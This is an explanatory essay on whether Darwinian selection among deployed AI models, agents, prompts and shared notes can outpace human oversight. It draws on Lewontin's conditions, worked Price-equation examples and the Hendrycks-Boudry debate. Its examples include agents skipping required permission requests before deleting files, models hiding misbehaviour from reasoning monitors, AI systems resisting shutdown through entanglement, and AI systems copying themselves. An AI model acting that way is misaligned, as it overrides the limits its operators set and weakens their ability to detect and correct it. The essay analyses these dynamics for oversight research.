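# Is evolutionary selection on deployed AI systems already outpacing human oversight?

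## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) release many versions of their systems. Some run in millions of copies, while others soon go out of service. New models usually build on earlier ones and keep much of what was in them. Some biologists and AI researchers think these are the conditions for evolution by natural selection, Darwin's explanation of how living things change without a designer. They warn that it will favour AI systems that people cannot control.

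Selection here means a change in how common a trait is, when the change comes about because carriers of the trait leave more copies, or stay in use longer, than other variants do. The warning about AI contains three separate assertions:

1. Selection acts on deployed AI systems.
2. It favours traits that people do not want, such as deceiving users or evading checks.
3. It spreads those traits faster than people can notice and correct them.

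Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. If customers keep the most reliable assistants and drop the rest, selection is occurring, but it favors a trait the customers want. An unwanted trait can also spread for a while and still be eliminated if somebody catches it early enough. Selection is *already* outpacing oversight only if all three claims are true of systems now in use, and much of the writing on the subject concerns systems that do not exist yet.

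### From Butler to the exchange of 2026

The idea of evolving machines is much older than the first digital computers of the 1940s and 1950s, though debates about it rarely look back further than that, as Taylor and Dorin (2018) observed in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*. In June 1863, Samuel Butler described the watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand. He proposed that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection had shaped plants and animals. People also made every new machine, and Butler expected that to continue, although he allowed that machines might one day acquire their own reproductive organs because this would serve human interests. He still concluded that machines would come to rule, and he called for all of them to be destroyed.

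Computer viruses later provided a working example. In their essay *Artificial Life* (1990), Farmer and Belin pointed out that the viruses of the time had clear lineages. The viruses evolved mainly through programmers rewriting them, since random changes to the code almost always broke it. Farmer and Belin expected people to edit the "genomes" of later artificial organisms for commercial ends, and the organisms eventually to do the editing themselves. They called this kind of evolution Lamarckian, after the naturalist who mistakenly thought that animals pass on traits they acquire in life. Software can evolve this way because engineers can write what they learn from one version directly into the next.

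In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applied the argument to present-day machine learning and predicted that competition would favour selfish AI agents. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry took up the theme in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2026. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected in the same journal that they had overstated how close the danger was, and they answered him in *Reply to Boudry* (2026).

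### Lewontin's conditions

All these writers assume that evolution by natural selection does not need genes. What it does need is the subject of a passage by the American geneticist Richard Lewontin, which Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, called perhaps the most commonly cited summary. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, named three conditions:

- **Variation:** individuals in a population differ in form or behaviour.
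- **Differential fitness:** the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
- **Inheritance:** parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

A population evolves as long as these conditions hold. Lewontin did not specify how traits must be inherited, and cultural transmission would work as well as chromosomes. He also did not require competition for scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, its share of the population rises even though neither takes anything from the other.

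In 1985 Lewontin's condition of inheritance, as quoted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, was that offspring must resemble their parents in their traits. The earlier version required resemblance in fitness. The difference matters for AI because selection can spread a behaviour only if later versions keep it. A new model may sell as well as its predecessor because it carries the same brand, yet behave quite differently.

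Hendrycks calls this condition "retention" and requires only that each iteration tend to resemble the one before. He counts even models trained from scratch, because developers reuse architectures, datasets and training environments. That reuse seems enough to preserve a general trait such as fluency, but it is weaker evidence that a particular unwanted habit will carry over.

Several parts of an AI system can vary and persist. An AI agent is a program that uses a model, often along with tools such as a web browser, to carry out tasks over many steps. In a letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) list prompts, memories, adapters (small sets of weights that modify a larger model), tools and code among the things that agents could inherit.

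| What varies | How a later system can inherit it | What one more copy would be |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts | A developer fine-tunes an earlier model, merges two, or trains a new one on an old one's output | Another running instance, or another model with largely the same weights |
| Prompts, the written instructions that an agent works from | A user or an agent reuses the text, often with edits | Another agent under the same instructions |
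| Agent software, the code and tools around a model | Programmers or coding agents build on existing code | Another installation |
| Notes that agents share | An agent reads what an earlier one wrote | Another agent that acts on the note |

Copies of an AI system are harder to count than animals. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes a running instance from its lineage, the series of systems in which each derives from an earlier one. It cites OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. If all the agents used the same weights, they were copies of one variant, and selection had no differences in weights to act on, though the agents' notes could still have differed.

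*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can undergo Darwinian evolution even if its members never reproduce. By that reasoning, an AI system can succeed under selection by staying in use at one hospital as well as by spreading to new ones. The fitness of an AI variant is therefore the rate at which people or programs copy it, deploy it or keep it in use, relative to other variants.

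### Levels of selection

In 1970, Lewontin mainly wanted to show that the same conditions can hold for molecules, cells, organisms and populations, and that selection at one level can oppose selection at another. For example, in a red mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus*, selection among hereditary particles favours an abnormal kind, which crowds out the normal one inside the fungus. Selection among organisms works against the abnormal kind, because a fungus that ends up with only that kind dies.

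At least four levels matter for AI:

- **Model versions.** Developers derive new versions from some models and abandon others, partly according to what customers use.
- **Running agents.** Operators duplicate an agent that does its job and shut down one that does not, even where both run on the same model.
- **Behaviours that agents pick up from one another.** A shortcut written into a shared file can spread through a group of agents while the number of agents and their weights stay the same.
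- **Companies.** A firm that grows puts more copies of its own systems into use, and a firm that fails may take its models with it.

Selection among AI agents and selection among the companies that make them can favor different traits. A shortcut might spread quickly among agents but drive away their maker's customers. A company can also outlast its product, as in the history of web browsers, which Hendrycks uses to illustrate evolution outside biology. Users left Internet Explorer, and Microsoft issued its final version in 2022, but Microsoft continued with a new browser built on the same technology as its rival Chrome. A count of companies would have shown no change, even as one browser design was taking over.

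Philosophers of biology make a related distinction between replicators and interactors. A replicator produces copies of itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes an interactor as something that interacts, as a whole, with its environment and so makes some replicators more successful than others. In a deployed AI product, the weights are roughly the replicator and the working agent is roughly the interactor. Customers judge the agent's work, but a habit they never noticed can be copied along with the weights.

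### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller and colleagues divide AI evolution into two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control copying, as dog breeders do. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes, so competition determines which variants spread. Boudry makes the same distinction in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, using the terms "domestication" and "going feral".

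Farmer and Belin had described a small example of selection by a person and another of selection without one. Richard Dawkins wrote a program that drew branching figures, "biomorphs", from a handful of artificial genes. A person picked the figures that looked pleasing, and those bred. In another program, VENUS, pieces of code mutated and competed for space in a computer's memory, and simple self-copying forms emerged without anyone picking them. VENUS ran inside a specialised environment with no way out into the rest of the computer, so selection without a chooser can take place under complete containment. In that respect, VENUS falls short of a full ecosystem scenario.

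A person or company can also control the copying without controlling the selection criteria, or the reverse. A company may have sole control over which model runs on its servers but choose that model based on the clicks of millions of users. Conversely, a person may give an agent a precise goal but leave it free to start more copies of itself. Rana and Singh find the distinction useful but doubt that regulators can apply it without measurable thresholds.

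### Selection and optimisation within a run

Much confusion comes from treating every change in an AI system's behaviour as evolution. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to raise its score. An agent at work may likewise try one approach after another until a test passes. Neither process requires one variant to leave more copies than another. Both can end in specification gaming, where a system meets the letter of a test or goal while defeating its purpose. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which training penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning, and the models learned to hide the misbehaviour. Whether models that do this then become more widely used than models that don't is a separate question.

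The Price equation, which Hendrycks calls central to describing the evolution of traits, makes the division exact. It splits the change in a trait's average value, z̄, from one generation to the next into two terms:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

Here w is the number of copies an individual leaves, w̄ is the average of w, z is the individual's trait value, and Δz is the difference between that value and the average among its copies. The covariance term measures selection. It differs from zero only when individuals with higher trait values tend to leave more or fewer copies than others. The remaining term covers every change between an original and its copies, including retraining.

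Suppose 20 of 100 agents have a habit of skipping checks. Operators make three copies of each agent with the habit and two of each other agent, then retire the originals. The new generation has 220 agents, 60 of them with the habit, so the habit's share has risen from 20 to about 27 per cent entirely through selection. If operators instead replaced every agent with one copy, and retraining gave the habit to 10 of the 80 that lacked it, the share would rise more, to 30 per cent, without any selection.

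Whether a process counts as selection or optimisation does not depend on whether it happens in a laboratory. Developers sometimes generate many prompts or models, score them and derive the next batch from the best. This is selection, and Boudry counts it as domestication because people define the benchmarks. Rana and Singh describe Continual Harness, a system in which an agent refines its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. This is optimisation as long as the refined material stays with that agent. Selection can begin once other agents start work from it and some agents' material is used more widely than others'.

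The ability to copy oneself is another distinct idea. Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, point to AI systems that have replicated themselves in tests. They grant that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but think it opens the way to an ecosystem scenario.

### Autonomy and oversight

Autonomy is how long a system acts without a person's decision, and what consequences its actions have. Duration alone is a poor measure, because an agent that sorts photographs for ten hours may matter less than one that moves money in ten seconds. Lo and Zhao use the word more narrowly to mean an AI lineage's ability to recover from failures and grow without human help. An agent can be highly autonomous in the everyday sense and still depend on people for every server it runs on.

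Oversight is people's ability to notice what a system does, judge it, and correct or stop it, in that order. It fails if any step fails. Staff may never see a harmful action, may see it in a log but take it for normal, or may recognise it but have no way to withdraw the agent. The safeguards that Rana and Singh propose fit different steps. Independent logs of risky actions help people notice problems, thresholds fixed in advance help them judge, and agent variants that an operator can revoke help them make corrections. Correction also has to reach whatever carries the trait. If an agent has left its habit in a shared file, other agents can still pick it up after that agent is shut down.

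The oversight lag is the time from an unwanted behaviour's first appearance to its effective correction. How far a trait spreads in that time depends on selection pressure, meaning how strongly the environment favours its carriers, and on the length of a generation. In Lewontin's example from the evening primrose, one type of pollen has an advantage of 2.7 to 1 and would cut its rival's frequency to a tenth in 2.3 generations. The same arithmetic applies to any copied variant, because each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by the advantage. With an advantage of 10 per cent, a trait takes about 48 generations to spread from 1 per cent of a population to half. That is about seven weeks for notes that agents copy every day, and twelve years for models that a company replaces every three months.

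## How to tell selection beyond human control from ordinary product iteration

Suppose a company runs 100 coding agents that should ask a person's permission before they delete files. Some agents skip the request, and the share that skips it grows over several months. Selection could explain the growth, because agents that do not wait finish sooner and operators start more copies of them. But the developers may have relaxed the rule, or each agent may have learned on its own that skipping saves time. A chart of the share would look much the same in all three cases.

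Developers select when they keep the best of several versions, so even firm evidence of selection would not show whether anyone has lost control of it.

### Four questions about a trait

Selection is outpacing oversight of a trait only if the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

1. **Is the trait heritable?** Later copies or versions must keep it.
2. **Do its carriers spread because of it?** They must gain copies, or stay in use longer, on account of this trait and not some other feature they share.
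3. **Does it spread against the developers' wishes?**
4. **Does it spread faster than people correct it?**

Ordinary product iteration usually gives a yes to the questions about heritability and cause, and a no to the question about wishes.

An investigator first has to decide what to count. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) lists four things that any claim about selection must specify: the unit of selection, the arena in which the units compete, the character under selection, and the target, meaning the measure of success. In the example, the unit is a running agent, the arena is the company's 100 agents, the character is skipping permission requests, and the target is the number of copies that operators make. If all 100 agents run on one model version, an investigator who counts versions instead of agents has nothing to compare.

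**Heritability.** Researchers can directly test whether a habit such as skipping permission requests is inherited by copying agents with and without it, giving all the copies the same tasks, and checking whether copies of the agents with the habit skip more often. Large-scale evidence on inheritance exists mainly for openly published models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and build on one another's. Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. This suggests that the changes aren't random and that developers who adapt a model tend to change it in the same direction. The comparison also used the models' published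 descriptions, such as their licences, languages and intended tasks. It shows that families keep some features, but a habit like skipping permission requests might still vanish the first time somebody retrains the model.

Agents with a trait can spread for reasons unrelated to it. For example, agents that skip permission requests might also run on a cheaper model, and operators might copy them to save money. Biologists call this hitchhiking. Researchers can rule it out by giving the habit to some agents at random, removing it from others, keeping everything else the same, and counting the copies. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* describes several attempts to study selection in terms of such interventions, using formal methods to work out what would have happened under a different one.

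In *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper on whether natural selection will make AI selfish, Boudry and Friederich point out that Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't specify who or what does the selecting. They distinguish domesticated from feral AI by who controls its reproduction. They add that domesticated systems need not be safe, since an army could deliberately breed AI systems for lethality. So if humans still control a system's reproduction, selection on it hasn't escaped their control, but the resulting traits may still be dangerous.

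It is also hard to establish after the fact what developers wanted. A company may say it dislikes a behaviour while profiting from it. The most useful evidence is a rule written before the behaviour spread, along with a real attempt to remove it. If the company knows about the behaviour, could remove it and keeps it because customers like it, then it has chosen that behaviour, whatever its published principles say. If nobody knew about the behaviour, an existing rule against it is enough to count it as unwanted.

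How fast a trait spreads means little unless it is compared with how long overseers take to correct that trait in the same population. Comparing the fastest-spreading trait anywhere with the slowest regulator would always make oversight look hopeless.

### Rival explanations of the same facts

At least four other processes can make an unwanted trait more common.

*Deliberate design* is the simplest explanation. Developers may write the trait into a system, train for it, or accept it in exchange for something else, such as speed. A press report or a user's complaint may then describe the trait as an accident even though an internal document shows that the developers chose it.

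*Chance* matters most when there are few variants. Operators might duplicate whichever agent was at hand, and its habits would spread with it.

*Optimisation within one run* can lead many agents that face the same badly designed test to the same shortcut, although none of them got it from another. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to distinguish three cases. In the Darwinian case, each individual's behaviour is fixed and only the shares of different types change. In the Lamarckian case, individuals also learn, and their descendants inherit what they learned. In the agent-directed case, individuals also generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. If the evaluation rewards the wrong thing, a wider search leads agents to the wrong behaviour faster. Natural selection in the model responds to real outcomes and can eventually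 correct the error, though perhaps slowly. Search can therefore make behaviour worsen rapidly even while selection works against the change.

Boudry and Friederich make a similar distinction for deception. They argue that it would count as Darwinian only if selfishness built up gradually over many generations of AI systems without the designers responding effectively. If a new model deceived people from its first day in use, that would suggest that its training was the cause.

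Competition among companies can spread a trait that has no effect on which agents each company copies. If a company whose agents skip permission requests wins customers through lower prices, skipping them becomes more common across the market, even though the share of agents that do this stays the same within every company.

These explanations are hard to separate while a trait is spreading. They differ more in what they predict after somebody tries to remove it.

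| Explanation | What the spread should look like | What should follow a correction or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate design | The trait arrives with a release or a change of settings, in all copies at about the same time | It goes and stays away until developers restore it |
| Chance | The trait rises in some groups of agents and falls in others, with no consistent advantage | Any carriers that remain are as likely to lose ground as to regain it |
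| Optimisation within one run | Agents with no contact and no recent common ancestor develop the same trait under the same test or goal | Fresh agents develop it again until somebody changes the test or goal |
| Competition among companies | The trait follows its maker's market share, as do the maker's other habits | The company keeps growing without the trait |
| Selection beyond human control | Carriers gain on otherwise similar agents, within one company and on the same tasks | Surviving carriers regain their share, or the trait returns through copies, notes or code that people did not reach |

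A trait that returns after a correction is therefore suggestive, but it fits two rows of the table. To tell which one applies, an investigator would start some agents from a clean copy, with no access to shared notes or code, and give them the usual work. If these agents soon skip permission requests too, they are learning the habit from the task, and inheritance isn't needed to explain it. If only agents exposed to the old notes or code pick up the habit, it is being passed on.

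In practice, a company that discovers dangerous behaviour in its AI system will probably change the prompt, retrain the model and tighten its monitoring in the same week. This is sensible, but it makes it hard to learn which change worked. Optimisation and selection can also both contribute to the same behaviour. For example, an agent may find a shortcut through optimisation and write it into a shared file, where selection can then act on it.

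### What the Price equation can and cannot settle

The Price equation, introduced earlier, gives a way to keep accounts of such a mixture:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

The covariance term is selection, and biologists call the other term transmission.

If half of the 100 agents skip permission requests, z = 1 for 50 agents and z = 0 for the other 50. Over one generation, operators replace each skipper with an average of 1.2 copies and each of the other agents with an average of 1.0. The average number of copies per agent, w̄, is therefore 1.1. The covariance of w and z is the average of w times z minus the product of their averages, or 0.6 − (1.1 × 0.5) = 0.05. Dividing by 1.1 gives about 0.045, so selection alone raises the skippers' share from 50 to 54.5 per cent. A direct count gives the same share, since 60 of the 110 copies skip permission requests.

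Reviewers could hold the share at 50 per cent by retraining five of the carriers' 60 copies (8.3 per cent) to ask permission again. This correction makes the transmission term in the equation −0.045, which exactly cancels the selection term.

Shutting agents down affects a different part of the equation. If the reviewers withdraw copies without replacing them, they must remove ten of the 60 skippers to leave 50 agents of each kind. This lowers the number of copies that the skippers leave to 1.0 each, and the covariance falls to zero. An investigator who looked only at the final numbers would conclude that skipping had no advantage, when people were actually cancelling it.

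The 8.3 per cent figure holds only when half the agents are carriers. When carriers are rare, they compete almost entirely against non-carriers, so their advantage has a larger effect. At a share of 1 per cent, reviewers would have to retrain 16.5 per cent of the carriers' copies to prevent any growth. A team that retrained 8.3 per cent in every generation would let a rare habit spread towards half the population and level off there. To eliminate the habit, the team would have to retrain more than one copy in six. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes a similar balance in biology, where selection often improves a trait while faulty transmission degrades it, until the two effects cancel out.

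Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that the equation is a mathematical identity. It follows from the definitions of its terms and holds for any two populations whose members an observer can connect as ancestors and descendants. Its transmission term covers everything apart from selection, including, in Frank's example, a lightning strike. Critics have called the equation an empty tautology, like a footballer's remark that the way to win is to score more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that the remark is useful to a child who does not yet know the aim of the game, and that the equation likewise defines selection. On either view, the equation cannot fail, so its fit to a set of AI systems is no evidence for any theory about them.

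The covariance also doesn't show who chose which agents to copy. In the example, skippers left 1.2 copies each. A manager might have ordered the extra copies because those agents were quick, customers might have asked for them, a faulty script might have launched them, or the agents might have launched them without permission. The covariance is 0.05 in every case, but only the last case resembles the ecosystem scenario. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a population in which people's rewards alone determine which agents are copied. When people reward finishing the task, agents that finish it are copied and agents that observe a rule of conduct leave no copies, and when people reward good conduct, the reverse happens. If people mostly reward finished tasks, rule-breaking will spread in such a population through human choices alone.

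The equation does help to show when selection is not the cause of a trend. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five singers in the previous generation. In the first of three versions, learners preferred teachers with simple, repetitive songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but tended to simplify what they learned. In the third, they preferred teachers with complicated songs but forgot so many details that their own songs came out simpler. Songs became simpler in all three versions, and the charts looked almost identical, although selection favoured simplicity in the first, had no effect in the second and opposed simplicity in the third.

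Retraining can change an AI lineage without selection, much as forgetful singers changed the songs. Laufer and colleagues found that licences on Hugging Face drift from restrictive terms towards permissive ones as developers adapt models, and they suggest that preferences for open source may be responsible. If the drift happens because developers relabel the models they adapt, it belongs to the transmission term. It would be selection only if models with permissive licences also had more descendants. We can't tell which from the drift alone, and the same is true of any chart that shows an AI behaviour becoming more common with each release.

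When companies compete, selection between them has to be separated from selection among the agents within each one. Frank notes that the equation can be applied to groups and then again to their members. For example, two companies might have 100 agents each, with 80 skipping permission requests at the first and 20 at the second. If the first company doubles in size, the second stays the same size, and neither changes its mix, the share of all agents that skip requests rises from 50 to 60 per cent, even though skippers have no advantage within either company. Pooling the agents would show selection for skipping, but separating the companies first would show that the entire change came from their different growth rates. Researchers would then have to find out whether skipping requests contributed to the first company's growth.

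Zhong, Frey and Hilbert (2022) did a study of this general kind on software in *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drives of the institutional evolution*, following privately run Minecraft servers from November 2014 to November 2016. Administrators govern these servers by installing plugins, small programs that enforce rules, and a server succeeds by attracting and keeping players. The researchers found positive selection for plugins that give administrators control and for plugins that broadcast information, but no significant effect for plugins that support communication between players or regulate trade. At the same time, forces other than selection were reducing the share of administrative plugins.

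They acknowledge that the covariance doesn't show which way causation runs. Administrative plugins may help a server grow, or growing servers may need more administration. Their sample also leaves out many early failures. They kept 14,859 of about 370,000 servers and excluded, among others, roughly 70,000 that did not survive for a month. Those failures are part of selection, and a study of AI agents that included only the agents still running would have the same gap.

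### Neutral models and the role of chance

Chance alone could also produce a rise from 50 to 54.5 per cent in a small population. If each of 100 new agents copies a random member of the previous 100, the habit's share will typically move up or down by about five percentage points in one generation, even if the habit gives no advantage. Among 10,000 agents the typical movement is only half a point, so a rise of 4.5 points would be very hard to attribute to chance. Gardner describes the usual remedy, which is to define fitness as the number of copies an individual would leave on average across everything that might have happened. This removes luck from the definition, but an investigator still has to estimate that average from what did happen.

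Researchers who study culture use neutral models to account for chance. In a neutral model, people copy variants at random, new variants appear occasionally, and no variant has an advantage. The further real data depart from this baseline, the stronger the evidence for selection.

Newberry and Plotkin (2021), in *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture*, applied this baseline to the first names of 245 million people born in the United States from 1935 onwards. Earlier studies had looked at how many names were common and how many were rare at one time, and could not rule out random copying. Newberry and Plotkin ruled it out easily by tracking changes from year to year. Names given to about one in 10,000 babies tended to become 1.4 per cent more common each year, while names given to more than one in 100 became 1.6 per cent less common. *Inferring processes of cultural transmission*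 (2017) also favours records of change over snapshots, and argues that rare variants are critical for distinguishing random copying from a preference for novelty. Public rankings of AI systems list the most popular ones, so they leave out many of the rare variants such a test would need.

Ruling out chance does not show that a particular trait is responsible for a model's spread. In Newberry and Plotkin's study, whether a name gained or lost popularity depended partly on how common it already was, regardless of the name itself. Their data on pedigree dogs more closely resemble the AI market. Using registrations of more than 50 million dogs in the United States between 1926 and 2005, they found that rare breeds grew faster than common ones, and that a simple preference for new breeds could reproduce both this pattern and the breeds' cycles of boom and bust. AI users also move to new models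 because they are new, so any habit that comes with the latest release will appear to have an advantage over the habits of older models. A fair test would compare models of the same age with and without the habit.

A mismatch with a simple neutral model may not indicate selection. *Random copying in space* (2011) notes that a neutral model need only lack selection, but the usual versions add other restrictive assumptions. It examines what happens when individuals copy only from those near them in a network. AI agents that share notes within one company but not between companies form a similar network, so a habit could be common in one company and absent from another because of which files the agents can read.

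### Spread compared with the oversight lag

If a trait passes the tests of heritability, cause and developers' wishes, the remaining question is how fast it spreads. With copying rates of 1.2 for systems that have the trait and 1.0 for those that don't, a trait that starts at 1 per cent of the population, a ratio of 1:99, reaches half in ln 99 / ln 1.2, or about 25 generations. This is roughly half the number needed with the 10 per cent advantage considered earlier.

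The table converts this into calendar time for prompts or notes that agents update daily, for a weekly cycle, and for variants that compete once per seven-week release cycle. It also shows how far the trait would spread from 1 per cent if people took 30 or 180 days to correct it, counting only completed generations.

| Length of a generation | Time from 1% to 50% | Share after a 30-day lag | Share after a 180-day lag |
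|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 25 days | 71% | Over 99.9% |
| One week | 25 weeks | 2% | 49% |
| Seven weeks | 3.4 years | 1% | 1.7% |

A six-month delay would be tolerable in the slowest of these cases but far too long in the fastest. To keep the trait below 5 per cent, people would have to correct it within about nine generations, which is nine days with daily updates but more than a year with seven-week releases.

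A trait that begins in one agent in 10,000 needs about 50 generations to reach half of all agents, only twice as many as a trait that begins in one in 100. But for nearly all of the first 25 generations, fewer than 1 per cent of agents would have the rarer trait, so spot checks would probably miss it. This slow start is more extreme in Lo and Zhao's model. When selection among fixed behaviours is the only force, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the favoured behaviour is rare enough at the start.

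These calculations assume a constant advantage and a population large enough for luck to average out. They also assume that variants compete, which may be wrong for the largest AI products. When a company replaces one model with another for all its users, a habit in the new model can go from no users to every user in a day, faster than anything in the table. The company can often reverse the change just as quickly. Such a change may be a serious failure of oversight, but it is not selection, because models with the habit did not outcompete models without it. The calculations suit cases where many variants run side by side and people or programs copy the more successful ones, such as prompts, shared notes and adapted versions of open models.

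The oversight lag needs equal care, because it does not end with a public announcement or a patch that few operators install. If a correction reaches only some carriers, the trait continues to spread from a lower share. At an advantage of 1.2, removing 90 per cent of the carriers of a rare trait delays its spread by only about 13 generations.

### The records an investigator would need

Nettle explains that applying the Price equation requires the trait's value in every ancestor and descendant, and a full record of which ancestors influenced which descendants and how strongly. Researchers can calculate fitness only after copying has happened, so the newest generation has no fitness value yet. Testing for selection beyond human control also requires records of what people intended and how they responded.

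| Record | Why it matters | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| The parents of each model, prompt, note or piece of agent code | Shows whether the trait passes from one version to the next | Partly public for open models; mostly private for closed products and for companies' own agents |
| The behaviour of each version on the same tasks, before and after copying | Separates selection from retraining | Public tests cover some released models; records of agents at work are mostly private |
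| The number of running copies of each variant and how long each stays in use, including failures | Measures fitness | Downloads and published descendants give a rough guide for open models; companies keep detailed counts to themselves |
| The reasons for copying, keeping or retiring a variant | Shows who or what is selecting, and whether the spread was intended | Almost always private |
| The dates on which the trait appeared, someone noticed it, and a correction reached its carriers | Gives the oversight lag | Public for some incidents, usually in part |

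Open models offer the best public record of descent. Hugging Face labels many models with the ones they came from, and publishes download figures and creation dates, which are accurate from March 2022. Laufer and colleagues used this record to trace 146 descendants of a single IBM language model over five generations. Of its 18 immediate descendants, only two had descendants of their own. But the record is incomplete. About a third of all models on the site had no model card, the document that describes what a model is for and what risks it carries. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because one downloaded copy may serve a whole company and another may never be run.

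Where labels are missing, researchers can try to infer descent from the models themselves. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) does this for language models by assuming that each adapted model has exactly one parent and that no intermediate model is missing from the collection. Either assumption can fail outside a controlled study, because developers merge models, which gives the result two or more parents, and companies often keep intermediate versions private. Shared notes and code depart even further from the one-parent assumption, because an agent may draw on hundreds of them. Nettle quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark that with too many parents there are no parents at all. The number of copies each ancestor leaves then no longer has a clear meaning, so the covariance cannot be calculated.

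Companies that run agents at scale can test for selection much better than outsiders can, because they can log which prompt or note each agent started from and randomly assign a habit to some agents and not others. An outsider usually sees only that a behaviour has become more common, or that it came back after a company said it was fixed. That evidence is often enough to reject one of the four rival explanations, but rarely all of them.

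## Arguments from evolutionary theory, for and against

Because few of these records are public, most writers on AI and natural selection have reasoned from what evolution does in nature to what AI systems will probably become. Both sides accept Lewontin's conditions and use many of the same examples, but they disagree about which traits selection will favour, whether it matters that people do the selecting, and how near the danger is.

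### Competition and the off switch

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises hold, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Some developers may build unselfish agents, but he expects selfish ones to outcompete them.

Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, has no idea what it is doing when it makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant. Hendrycks says an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense. This definition is so broad that it would cover a spreadsheet that replaced bookkeepers, even though customers wanted the spreadsheet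 and could delete it at any time. The danger he describes depends on narrower traits, such as deception, power-seeking and resistance to being switched off.

The premise that natural selection may dominate rests on competition. Companies and armed forces hand work to AI agents, which are cheaper and more efficient than people. Supervisors check the results carefully at first, but after months or years without a mistake they drop the checks to save time. An organisation that keeps checking spends time that its rivals save. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented global coordination could stop this process.

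Hendrycks also argues from the history of AI that the fittest models have had fewer and fewer safety properties. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Large language models learn from huge amounts of text, and their makers understand much less about how they work. This history is good evidence that competition can make developers give up transparency, but weaker evidence of selection beyond human control, since developers knew what they were giving up and accepted it in exchange for performance.

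Hendrycks expects selection to favour unwanted traits because constraints limit what an agent can do. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus some illegal ones, so it should do at least as well on any task. Selection would then favour the second agent if people chose agents only by their results. But customers may also care how an agent gets its results, and a bank might reject the second agent because of its extra options.

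He then compares two AI systems, one that is easy to turn off and another so entangled in daily operations that turning it off would cause trouble. Owners are more likely to turn off the first, so the second persists. This is the most secure step in his argument, because it doesn't require the systems to reproduce or be cunning. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* supports it by treating reproductive output as only one proxy for fitness and survival as another way to contribute to future populations.

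Selective retirement can greatly increase the share of entangled systems, which are harder to shut down. If owners start with equal numbers of simple and entangled systems and retire 30 per cent of the simple ones and 10 per cent of the entangled ones each year, the entangled ones make up 78 per cent of the survivors after five years. But this only changes the proportions of existing systems. AI would become steadily better at resisting shutdown only if developers derived new versions from the survivors and those versions kept whatever made shutdown difficult. A difficulty that lies in a customer's office procedures would not carry over to later models.

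Evolution also produces altruism in some circumstances. Animals help their relatives and others who are likely to return the favour. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks thinks these circumstances are unlikely to arise for AI systems that surpass people in every aspect of cognition. That may be right, but it's a claim about future systems. Present systems still depend on people for electricity, hardware and customers, so selection should tend to favour those that serve people well.

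### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues are more cautious than Hendrycks about the present. In their PNAS paper of April 2026, they write that "evolvable AI" "may soon emerge". They define it as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they acknowledge two limits: people still maintain the systems, and deployment policies still restrict open-ended evolution.

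Several existing techniques could make AI evolvable. Developers already breed learning algorithms, prompts and models, and merged models and adapters can carry useful changes from one system to another. AI systems could also gain new functions without the long wait for a lucky mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with bacteria that acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes from quite different lineages. A language model might similarly predict what function it needed to survive and replicate, then find the code for it.

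The authors do not think such a system would have to match human intelligence to be dangerous. They give the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more complex than itself, in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), their opponent agrees that the debate focuses too much on human-level intelligence.

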